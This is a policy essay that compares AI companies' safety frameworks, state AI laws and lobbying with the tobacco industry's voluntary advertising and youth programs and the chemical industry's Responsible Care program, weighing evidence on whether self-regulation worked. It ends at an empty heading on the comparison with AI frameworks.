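New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it required frontier developers to have safety protocols and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That month, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its policy work, wrote that the bill seemed to allow multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's author, Assemblymember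 Alex Bores, replied that it covered only companies that spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and that courts reserved maximum fines for severe violations.

Bores was right about smaller companies, because few small businesses could spend that much. Clark's concern about large fines for minor breaches was more defensible, but it also depended on courts being unusually harsh.

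In October, while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that similar laws in two large states might better withstand federal preemption. Hochul signed the bill in December after securing changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. When the law takes effect in January 2027, developers will still have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signing and repeated their calls for a federal law.

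In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm caused by their models. To qualify, a developer had to have published its safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it.

The Illinois proposal, SB 3444, would have used frameworks to displace existing liability law as well as to substitute for new regulation. A poor protocol would have helped a developer little in court under SB 1047, whereas SB 3444 would have given even a careless company a large benefit for publishing one. Supporters could reply that reckless companies would get no protection, and that fear of unlimited damages for other people's misuse could keep useful products off the market. But victims would have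 had to prove recklessness, which is harder to prove than ordinary negligence, and would have needed the company's internal records to do so.

A separate Illinois law, SB 315, includes a requirement for third-party safety auditors, which California had removed. It is the first such requirement in the country, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. Anthropic supported the bill.

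### Calls for binding rules in 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought transparency was enough. It said its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that such abilities justified stronger regulation. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards.

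Under a legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, developers would still write and publish their own frameworks. They would also have to certify each year that they were following them, publish risk reports every six months, and give an independent evaluator access to unredacted reports and their most capable models. The evaluator would publish its own review. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue.

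The proposal is less definite about the power to stop a release. Anthropic lists an agency with authority to prohibit deployments among "possible approaches" and says legislators could begin with something lighter. It refers throughout to ways to "block or deter" dangerous models, and fines alone might count as deterrence. It also suggests that the agency should act only on specified violations, and perhaps only through the courts. Even so, Anthropic has moved a long way since 2024, when it objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred.

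Anthropic also changed its position on federal preemption. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, says Congress should not override state law without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's plan. Under the full proposal, complying with the federal rules would not protect a developer from liability under state law. Illinois's SB 3444 would have offered developers that kind of protection in return for doing much less.

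In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. OpenAI was offering its own practices as a model for the law, having recently tightened its security in ways it said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

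Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could act as a "moat" by imposing costs that smaller developers could not afford, but that the protections might still be necessary. The moat argument is weaker while SB 53's full duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, but those companies include some of OpenAI's direct competitors, and legislators could later lower the threshold. OpenAI also had an interest in showing regulators that it had learned from the incident. In August, a group of state attorneys general had warned the company in writing that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law.

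OpenAI also hoped that "compatible" state laws could become the basis for a national framework, according to *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy* (Willing, 2026). Reuters reported that on September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Unlike its 2025 letter, this was a request for legislation, though a national law could still preempt stricter state ones.

In September, without waiting for Congress, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws (Wiener, Bores and Representative Daniel Didech) asked the companies to negotiate a pact to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, with verification by independent third parties. The legislators had spent years trying to turn voluntary commitments into law, but they sought another voluntary commitment because they considered the danger urgent. They stressed that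 the pact would not replace state, federal or international action.

On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The auditor provision goes further on paper than SB 53. But the accord is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it in court, though a company that falsely claimed to follow it might face a deception case. Trump had rejected AI guardrails two weeks earlier and vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" the industry. Given his opposition, the accord was closer to a substitute for federal law than a step toward it, whatever the companies intended.

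### Political spending

AI companies and their leaders have also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million in commitments. The network favors a single national approach over separate state laws, and it chose Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but voters and legislators could reasonably see it as a sign of what the company's leaders wanted. Also in August 2025, Meta set up its own political committee in California to support state candidates who favored lighter regulation.

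Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes blocking state laws without a stronger federal standard. In his June essay, Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's new proposals.

A donation of that size costs more than a letter of support, so it is better evidence that Anthropic wants regulation. It does not show how strict a law the company wants, since a developer could also gain by helping to elect legislators who favor the version it prefers.

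### The charge against Anthropic

Critics accuse Anthropic of weakening bills while claiming credit for supporting oversight. They point out that Amodei told a Senate panel in July 2023 that the government should require testing and auditing of powerful models. The company then opposed much of SB 1047's enforcement, and Amodei asked in 2025 for little more than transparency. Some make more serious allegations about private lobbying. They say Anthropic's representatives opposed mandatory scaling policies in Europe and that Clark pressed a member of Congress for federal preemption in late 2024. Those claims rest largely on unnamed sources and are hard to check.

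In his 2026 essay, Amodei listed the RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass, although Clark had publicly criticized it just after legislators approved it. Amodei's claim is more plausible for the amended version that Hochul signed, but he did not mention the earlier criticism or the changes.

Amodei says the policy had to follow the evidence. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws later. He also says transparency was not enough but seemed to be "all that was possible" politically.

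This explanation fits much of the record, including Anthropic's call for stricter rules once it believed the risks had become clear. It does not explain why Amodei recommended mandatory audits in 2023, when the risks were less clear than in 2025. The political argument has a similar problem, because California legislators passed a bill with audits in 2024 and Anthropic gave it only cautious support. Disclosure produces better evidence when an independent party checks it, so auditing companies against their own policies would have served Amodei's strategy without requiring the state to decide which safeguards worked.

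## The cigarette industry's advertising code and youth smoking programs

American cigarette makers ran voluntary programs on health and advertising from the 1950s onward. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release internal documents, so researchers can study their motives by comparing what executives promised the public with what they wrote to each other. No such archive exists for AI developers, and outsiders have to infer their motives from letters to legislators, securities filings and the accounts of former employees.

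### The Frank Statement of 1954

By the early 1950s researchers had published strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. In January 1954 most of the large cigarette companies responded with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. The companies said that people's health was "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and that they believed their products were not injurious. They promised to pay for research on smoking and health through a joint Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with a respected scientist in charge and advisers who had no stake in the industry.

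The committee came out of a public relations plan. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the companies' chief executives founded it with John W. Hill, who headed a powerful public relations firm. Hill persuaded them that paying for science would serve them better than avoiding it. The executives hoped to amplify skeptics, stir up controversy among scientists and convince smokers that they had nothing to fear.

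The committee gave grants to scientists, so the companies kept their promise to fund research, but they broke their larger promise to put health first. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, a federal court later found that the companies knew by January 1964 at the latest that scientists agreed smoking caused lung cancer, and that every one of them went on denying any harm. According to the court's summary, research the companies had paid for also confirmed that secondhand smoke was dangerous, and they denied that too.

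AI developers begin their safety frameworks by naming a hazard of their own product, which the cigarette makers refused to do. But the cigarette makers' control over research would have been a problem even if they had been candid about cancer, because they decided what to fund and what to tell the public about the results. AI developers likewise run most of the dangerous-capability tests on their own models and decide what goes into a system card. Anthropic's provision for external review deals with part of this problem.

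### The Cigarette Advertising Code and the 1965 law

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Within days the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed requiring health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. In April, while the FTC was considering the rule, the cigarette companies announced the Cigarette Advertising Code. They promised not to aim advertising at people under 21, not to use models who looked younger than 25, to stop using testimonials from famous athletes and entertainers, and to make health claims only with the approval of an administrator.

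They gave that job to Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey. He reviewed advertisements before they ran and could fine a company up to $100,000 for a violation. That is roughly $1 million in today's money, about the maximum penalty per violation under California's SB 53. On paper this went further than the AI frameworks do, since none of them lets an outsider block a launch or fine the developer. But the cigarette makers had written the code themselves, and a company that disliked it could leave, as Lorillard and American Tobacco did within a few years.

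The FTC was not satisfied, and in June 1964 it issued a rule that would have required every pack and advertisement to say that smoking was dangerous and could cause death from cancer and other diseases. The companies took their case to Congress, where they could point to the code as evidence that they were reforming their own advertising. The agency postponed its rule at the request of a House committee chairman, and Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act in July 1965.

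From 1966 the law required a milder warning on each pack: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs and, until July 1969, from requiring a health warning in advertisements. The FTC kept its general power to act against deceptive advertising but lost the power to require the warnings it had chosen as a remedy.

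It is hard to say how much the code contributed to this outcome. Legislators from tobacco-growing states had great influence in Congress, and broadcasters and publishers depended on cigarette advertising, so the companies might have won similar terms without it. But because the code covered advertising to the young and health claims, their allies in Congress could respectably argue that the industry was already fixing its advertisements and that a label on the pack was the only other measure needed.

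Federal limits on state regulation of cigarette advertising outlasted the industry's code. The 1969 federal law that banned cigarette advertising on television and radio also barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on grounds of smoking and health. In 2001 the Supreme Court relied on that provision to strike down Massachusetts's ban on outdoor cigarette advertising near schools and playgrounds.

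The clearest statements of what such codes were for come from later ones abroad. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a major UK-based tobacco company, showing that the companies knew voluntary agreements were ineffective but promoted them to keep out mandatory rules and gain credibility with governments. In Lebanon, a 1995 letter proposed a marketing code as "a demonstration of responsibility with Government", according to *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*. When the health ministry considered an advertising ban in 2000, an advertising executive and a colleague planned to offer voluntary concessions and youth programs, hoping to "put the matter to bed" for many years. These documents do not prove what American executives intended in 1964, but they show that the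 industry came to see codes this way.

The promise not to advertise to the young came up again four decades later, when the US government sued the companies. In *Written Direct Examination of Dean Krugman, Ph.D*, the government's marketing expert discussed the code and the Frank Statement. He concluded that cigarette advertising attracted new smokers under 18 and that the companies had promoted their brands effectively to teenagers. The companies' expert argued that advertising did not affect whether young people started smoking.

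### Youth smoking prevention campaigns

An internal 1981 Philip Morris report, included in OxySuisse's *Key tobacco industry documents related to youth smoking*, says that "today's teenager is tomorrow's potential regular customer" and that most smokers begin in their teens. In the same decade, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, began programs that it promised would discourage young people from smoking.

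In *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs*, Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002) analyzed internal industry documents and concluded that the industry started the programs to forestall laws restricting its activities. The programs described smoking as a choice for adults and did not discuss the health dangers or the effect of advertising. The researchers read nearly 500 documents and found no sign that the programs ever discussed addiction, according to a summary from UCSF, Glantz's university (*Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows*, 2002).

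In a 1991 document, Philip Morris said it would judge its youth initiatives by a "reduction in legislation introduced and passed restricting or banning our sales and marketing activities" and by the passage of new laws that favored the industry. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute asked its lobbyists to rate the programs' value as a legislative tool. The researchers found detailed assessments of the programs' legislative value but none of whether they reduced smoking. Such an evaluation could have existed in files the researchers did not find, but a company that wanted to know whether teenagers were smoking less would probably have left some record of trying to find out.

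A Tobacco Institute discussion paper also said that the programs supported the institute's aim of discouraging restrictions on cigarette advertising, and reinforced the belief that peer pressure, not advertising, caused young people to smoke, according to SourceWatch's *Tobacco Institute Youth Smoking Prevention Program Discussion Paper*. *The "We Card" program* (2010) found that a campaign giving shops materials to discourage sales to minors had two main purposes, to improve the industry's image and to reduce regulation. Another campaign urged parents to keep their children from smoking. According to *Harmful Marketing*, the industry introduced it in states that were considering marketing restrictions and used it to reassure politicians.

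Much of this research comes from opponents of the industry. Landman worked for the American Lung Association of Colorado, and an anti-smoking foundation paid for SourceWatch's tobacco pages. But the quotations are the companies' own words, so the conclusions do not depend on trusting the researchers.

### Whether the campaigns reduced smoking

Philip Morris launched its best-known campaign against youth smoking, "Think. Don't Smoke", on national television in December 1998 with a budget of $100 million. Teenagers in the advertisements explained why they did not smoke. In February 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, created under the tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with the states, launched a rival campaign called "truth". Its advertisements attacked the industry for marketing to young people and hiding the dangers of smoking.

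*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) compared the two campaigns using telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, one before "truth" began and another ten months into it. Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich (2002) give the details in a companion report. The surveys reached 3,439 people in the first round and 6,233 in the second, with response rates of about 52%. By the second round, 75% could recall a "truth" advertisement and 66% a Philip Morris one.

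Teenagers who had seen the "truth" advertisements were consistently more hostile to tobacco. Those who had seen Philip Morris's advertisements generally were not, and they were more open to smoking. They were also less likely to believe that cigarette companies lied about the health effects of smoking, according to The Communication Initiative's *Getting to the Truth*. If that effect is real, the Philip Morris campaign improved the company's reputation among the teenagers it was supposed to keep from smoking.

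The researchers called the Philip Morris campaign counterproductive, but their design was too weak to establish that. The first survey took place more than a year after the campaign began, so they had no baseline. Teenagers who were curious about smoking may also have paid more attention to advertisements on the subject. The foundation that ran "truth" paid for the research, and its president co-wrote the paper.

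In a later study, *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) followed the same students over time. They began with 34,740 students in seven communities and analyzed the 16,327 who answered all three surveys between 2000 and 2002. Among nonsmokers who at first had no intention of smoking soon, those with medium recall of the Philip Morris campaign had 1.47 times the odds of developing one compared with those with low recall, and those with high recall had 1.76 times the odds. The researchers found no link between recall of the campaign and the other four measures of intention or starting to smoke. Students with high recall of "truth" had 25% lower odds of becoming smokers than those with low recall.

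Researchers matched television ratings to surveys of about 103,000 students, so they did not have to rely on students' memories of the advertisements. They found little relation between the companies' youth advertisements and youth smoking. The evidence that "Think. Don't Smoke" failed is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Among older students, however, greater exposure to advertisements aimed at parents was associated with weaker beliefs that smoking was harmful and stronger approval of smoking.

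Philip Morris withdrew the youth advertisements in 2002 but planned to continue the parent campaign, according to *Philip Morris' Termination of Ineffective 'Anti-Smoking' Ads Is Positive Step* (Myers, 2002). Myers, who led the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, welcomed the withdrawal and urged tobacco companies to stop opposing prevention programs that worked.

### The racketeering judgment

The Justice Department sued the major cigarette companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress wrote mainly to fight organized crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had violated the act and conspired to violate it. She found that they had "knowingly and intentionally engaged in a scheme to defraud smokers and potential smokers" for financial gain.

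Her findings covered false statements about the health effects of smoking, addiction, supposedly safer "light" cigarettes, the companies' control of nicotine levels, and secondhand smoke. She also described the companies' youth programs as "not designed to effectively prevent youth smoking" (CNNMoney, 2006). The companies denied wrongdoing and said that their marketing had changed.

The penalty was light for such a long scheme. Kessler could not take away past profits because an appeals court had already ruled that the act allowed only remedies aimed at preventing future violations. She ordered the companies to publish corrections in newspapers, on television, in shops and on their websites. The appeals court upheld her main findings in 2009, but disputes over the corrections continued for years. The first ones appeared in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry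 Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

### What still applies to AI

Kessler's judgment rested on the difference between what the companies knew and what they said. AI developers publicize the main hazard of their technology, so a similar case against one would have to concern something narrower, such as a false claim about its safeguards.

The products also create different incentives. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, so a youth program that worked would have left Philip Morris with fewer future customers. An AI developer can block help with biological weapons and still sell its model to nearly everyone else. Its interests conflict as sharply with its framework only when the framework calls for a long delay or a pause.

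The two industries differ less clearly in their attitude to legislation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in 2026. But the 1965 law also suited the cigarette makers, because it replaced a strong warning with a weak one and kept states from requiring their own. Philip Morris later supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration, although several rivals opposed it. We can therefore learn less from whether a company supports a law than from the terms it asks for. Anthropic's 2026 position on federal preemption, which would protect state laws from a weak federal one, is nearly the reverse of the 1965 terms. OpenAI's 2025 proposal to California was closer to them.

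The 1991 Philip Morris document also suggests asking what an AI company counts as success for its framework. Anthropic's published aims for the RSP included informing legislation, whereas Philip Morris hoped for less legislation. AI developers also test whether their safeguards work, and the researchers found no sign that the cigarette makers did this. Both points favor the AI companies, but they rest largely on the companies' own public accounts, and Philip Morris's public account of its youth programs was also favorable.

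## The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The cigarette makers' files show what the companies intended. In the chemical industry, outsiders can check results because US law requires plants to report their toxic releases and their most serious accidents. Researchers have used those reports to compare companies in the industry's safety program, Responsible Care, with companies outside it.

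### From Bhopal to the six codes

In December 1984 a cloud of methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Officials estimated 3,000 deaths, and later estimates run as high as 20,000. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

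An accident at a careless chemical company also hurt its careful competitors. King and Lenox describe their shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery that any one boat can ruin. But unlike fishermen, who have to protect the fish, a trade association can protect the industry's reputation by changing what people believe.

Responsible Care began in Canada in the mid-1980s. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, launched its own version in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The association, which was founded in 1872 and later renamed itself the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 member companies that produced most of the industry's output. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted some form of the program, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, who studied the Canadian version.

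Every American member had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbors, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health and safety, chemical transport, and product stewardship, which meant looking after a chemical once customers had it. Together, the codes contained more than 100 management practices.

The codes specified what companies had to organize but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

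Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association said it would revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the program, but it had not expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law often restricts competitors from punishing one another. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on embarrassment, and held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could press those that lagged behind.

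This pressure may have had some effect. According to MIT News (1998), an association speaker told an MIT forum that a few companies had left and that "we saw monumental changes in others". In 1996 the association added a review by industry peers, but according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), the reviewers did not audit companies or look for breaches of regulations.

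### The invitation to "track us"

The association promoted Responsible Care in magazines such as *People* and *Newsweek*. In one advertisement, a child in a passing car asks what a chemical plant makes, and the parent realizes they do not know. The advertisement ended with the association's name and the line "We want you to know." Robert Roland, a former president of the association, said it did not want the public's trust and was "asking everyone to track us."

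The offer to be tracked could have been a costly signal, because a company with something to hide should be reluctant to make it. But the offer carries little risk if outsiders have no way to track the company. In 1992 the U.S. Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer group, tested whether they could by calling 192 facilities with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question.

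PIRG repeated the test six years later (LaPlante 1998, *Trust Us, Don't Track Us*). Staff and volunteers called 187 member facilities in 25 states, choosing those with the largest reported toxic releases. They asked seven questions, including which cancer-causing chemicals workers were exposed to and whether the plant had published its emergency plans. The callers asked for the plant's designated public contact, tried at least three times, and counted partial answers as full ones. They did not say they were calling for PIRG, because doing so in trial calls had made some plants less forthcoming.

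The callers never reached anyone who could answer their questions at 72 facilities (39%). The contact could not or would not answer any question at 33 facilities, answered some at 40, and answered all seven at 42 (22%). One contact in Delaware tracked down the caller at work and threatened to discredit him. Two plants, in New Hampshire and Indiana, mailed extra material to make sure their answers were complete.

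The result is less damning than PIRG made it sound, because some callers never reached a contact, which is different from being refused an answer. Among the 115 plants where callers did reach one, more than a third answered every question. PIRG called only companies in the program, so it could not show that members were worse than others. It was also campaigning for a stronger disclosure law at the time. Still, the callers were in the position of the parent in the advertisement, and most of them did not get the answers it had offered.

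The association's lobbying is harder to reconcile with its advertising. In 1986, two years after Bhopal, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It required large manufacturing plants to report each year how much they released of about 300 toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. According to LaPlante, the association opposed the law. When the EPA later proposed to add 286 chemicals to the list, the association sued to keep 152 of them off. It also fought proposals to collect data on how much of each chemical a plant used, rather than how much it released.

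An outsider who accepted the invitation to track the industry would have needed data on chemical use. Companies can have honest reasons to resist reporting rules, such as cost and trade secrets, and the association published a report disputing the success of two state laws that required such data. PBS's *Trade Secrets* contrasts the program's pledge to report publicly with manufacturers' efforts, over the same decade, to win legal guarantees that they could keep many pollution and worker exposure problems secret.

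### The security code and the Corzine bill

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress began to worry that terrorists might attack a chemical plant to release toxic gas. The EPA had identified 123 facilities where a worst-case release could endanger more than a million people. In October 2001 Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced a chemical security bill, S. 1602. According to Congressional Research Service (2003), it would have made owners reduce the hazards at their facilities.

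The main dispute was over reducing hazards. Corzine's next version, S. 157, called for "inherently safer" technologies where practicable (Congressional Research Service, 2004). A water-treatment plant could replace tanks of chlorine gas with bleach, for example. Supporters argued that fences and guards leave the gas in place, while a plant without it is a much less attractive target. The change would also protect neighbors from ordinary accidents. The Congressional Research Service acknowledged that it might cost more.

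The industry objected to letting officials judge how a company made its products. It argued that plant engineers understood their processes better, and that replacing one chemical could move the danger elsewhere, for example by adding truck deliveries. It could also say that its members were already acting, because in June 2002 the association had adopted a Responsible Care Security Code that required them to assess their vulnerabilities, make improvements and have outsiders verify the work. A Senate committee approved Corzine's bill unanimously in July, but the full Senate never voted on it.

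Federal officials doubted that the voluntary effort was enough. In October 2002, four months after the association adopted its code, the government's homeland security chief and the head of the EPA said that voluntary efforts alone could not assure the public. *Homeland Security* (2003), a report by Congress's investigative agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that no one had comprehensively assessed security at chemical facilities, so the state of their defenses was "unknown". GAO testified the following year that the association's members ran only about 1,000, or 7%, of the facilities covered by the EPA's rules on accidental chemical releases. Even if every member had fully complied with the code, it would not have covered the other facilities.

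The association came to support federal security rules that did not mandate safer technology. S. 994, a rival to Corzine's bill, was close to that position, requiring vulnerability assessments and security plans but lacking his provision on safer technologies. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2006) reported that the Department of Homeland Security still needed more authority over chemical plants.

Congress granted some authority in October 2006, in a short provision of the department's annual spending law. The department could set security standards for high-risk plants, inspect and fine them, and order them to close. But it could not reject a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure, so it could not require safer chemicals. It could also accept a private security program in place of its own rules if the program met the same requirements. That condition resembles the one California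 put on federal standards in SB 53.

The security code therefore did not prevent a law, but Congress took five years to pass one and left out the provision that the industry most disliked. The code was probably a minor cause of the delay and the omission. Republicans, who were generally more sympathetic to the industry's objections, controlled both houses of Congress from 2003 to 2006, and chemical companies were large political donors. The code was most useful to legislators who wanted a narrow law, because it let them describe the industry as a partner that needed only a federal backstop.

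### Pollution at member plants

A safety program that does not check its members may attract companies with poor records, a problem economists call adverse selection. King and Lenox reasoned that if outsiders cannot tell how a member behaves, a company with a poor record gains the most from joining, because it gets the same badge as the good performers. Membership also works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident the company can say that it followed accepted industry practice. Economists would also expect moral hazard, in which a company makes less effort once it has the badge.

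To test this, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 companies. They gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill triggers an emergency report, so one pound of a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

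Companies were more likely to be members if their plants were dirtier than their peers' or if they operated in a dirtier branch of the industry. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies. They warned against strong claims that the program had done harm, but were more confident that it had not helped.

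King and Lenox's evidence that poor performers joined for cover is weaker than it looks. The association made Responsible Care compulsory for all its members, and most companies in the 1990 sample presumably belonged before the program existed, so they can't have joined to hide behind it. Companies that joined later are a better test, and King and Lenox found little difference between them and existing members, with no sign of dirty companies rushing in. They also noted that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The data fit better with an unchecked program sheltering poor performers already in it than with one attracting them.

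Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with a similar plant outside the program. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase would offset nearly four years of average progress.

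Any such study is difficult because companies choose whether to join, and whatever leads them to join may also affect how much they pollute. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for influences on membership that should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. If New Jersey officials press Dow to clean up a plant there, for example, Dow has more reason to join the program, but the pressure itself should not reduce pollution at its Louisiana plant. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to Louisiana. The researchers ran statistical checks for this kind of problem.

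The size of the estimate also depends on choices about data and models. An earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* mostly found no effect, and only some of its calculations showed increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee. In that version's unadjusted figures, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, against 2.6% for other companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger attribute this difference to other characteristics of the members. They may be right, but such a large difference in the program's favor is a reason for caution about the finding that membership raised pollution. It is safer to conclude that two teams looked for a reduction caused by the program and could not find one.

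The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade that King and Lenox studied. The association could therefore truthfully advertise a big improvement, even though its program may not have contributed to it.

### Accidents at member plants

The same two economists found a more favorable result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 such accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

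A second method, which compared member plants with non-member plants that had seemed about equally likely to join, gave a much smaller estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The researchers estimated that even this would have saved about $180 million a year, because accidents at chemical plants are expensive.

The raw numbers again look worse for members. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the research for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show an accident rate of 1.59% a year at member plants and 1.12% at others. Their main model still finds a benefit because it estimates that member plants would have had a rate of 4.31% without the program, almost four times the rate at other companies' plants. Members may well have run more dangerous plants, but a gap that large is hard to believe. The main estimates are also statistically significant only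 by the loosest of the usual standards, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant even by that standard. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to 1995 through 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggested that the program might have helped only in its early years, or that other companies had since caught up.

If the safety gains were real, the companies' own interests could explain why they did not extend to pollution. An explosion can destroy a company's property, kill its workers and raise its insurance costs. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention and fixing errors, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting emissions often means buying new equipment or redesigning a process, and many of the chemicals in the inventory were not otherwise regulated, so a company could spend heavily and gain little. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran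 conclude that the success of such programs depends largely on the surrounding regulation, and that governments should treat them as a complement to their own rules.

The American Chemistry Council still promotes its members' safety record, which it says was "more than four times better" than that of American manufacturing as a whole as of 2024. That may be accurate, but the claim covers different industries and kinds of injury than the accident studies do, and it does not show what the members' record would have been without the program.

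### What required certification changed

By 2002 the program was losing support, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from it. That June the association decided to require independent certification. In October The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on research by Lenox, a Duke professor. The association's Terry Yosie replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. Yosie was answering a criticism about pollution partly by citing a program about terrorism, but the association had also accepted the researchers' main complaint.

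From 2005, every member had to hire an outside certifier and renew its certificate every three years. Basta, writing in the trade press, called the program's development "remarkable" even if it had begun as a way to avoid regulation. King claims some credit for the change. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that, by his account, found that his research with Lenox directly helped the program achieve its promise.

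Later studies found no such improvement. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from 821 member and non-member plants before and after the new rule, using data from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Because accidents are rare, a small effect would be easy to miss, so this is weaker evidence than the emissions result.

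One likely reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had a working management system, which it could have without cutting its emissions by any particular amount. King and Lenox had recommended a stronger measure, letting informed outsiders investigate and punish companies. The association required outside checks, but it is not clear that failing members faced much of a penalty. A researcher at the Center for Effective Government (2015), a watchdog group, wrote to the association because he could not find out from its website how the program treated members that broke safety and environmental laws.

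### Comparison with AI safety frameworks

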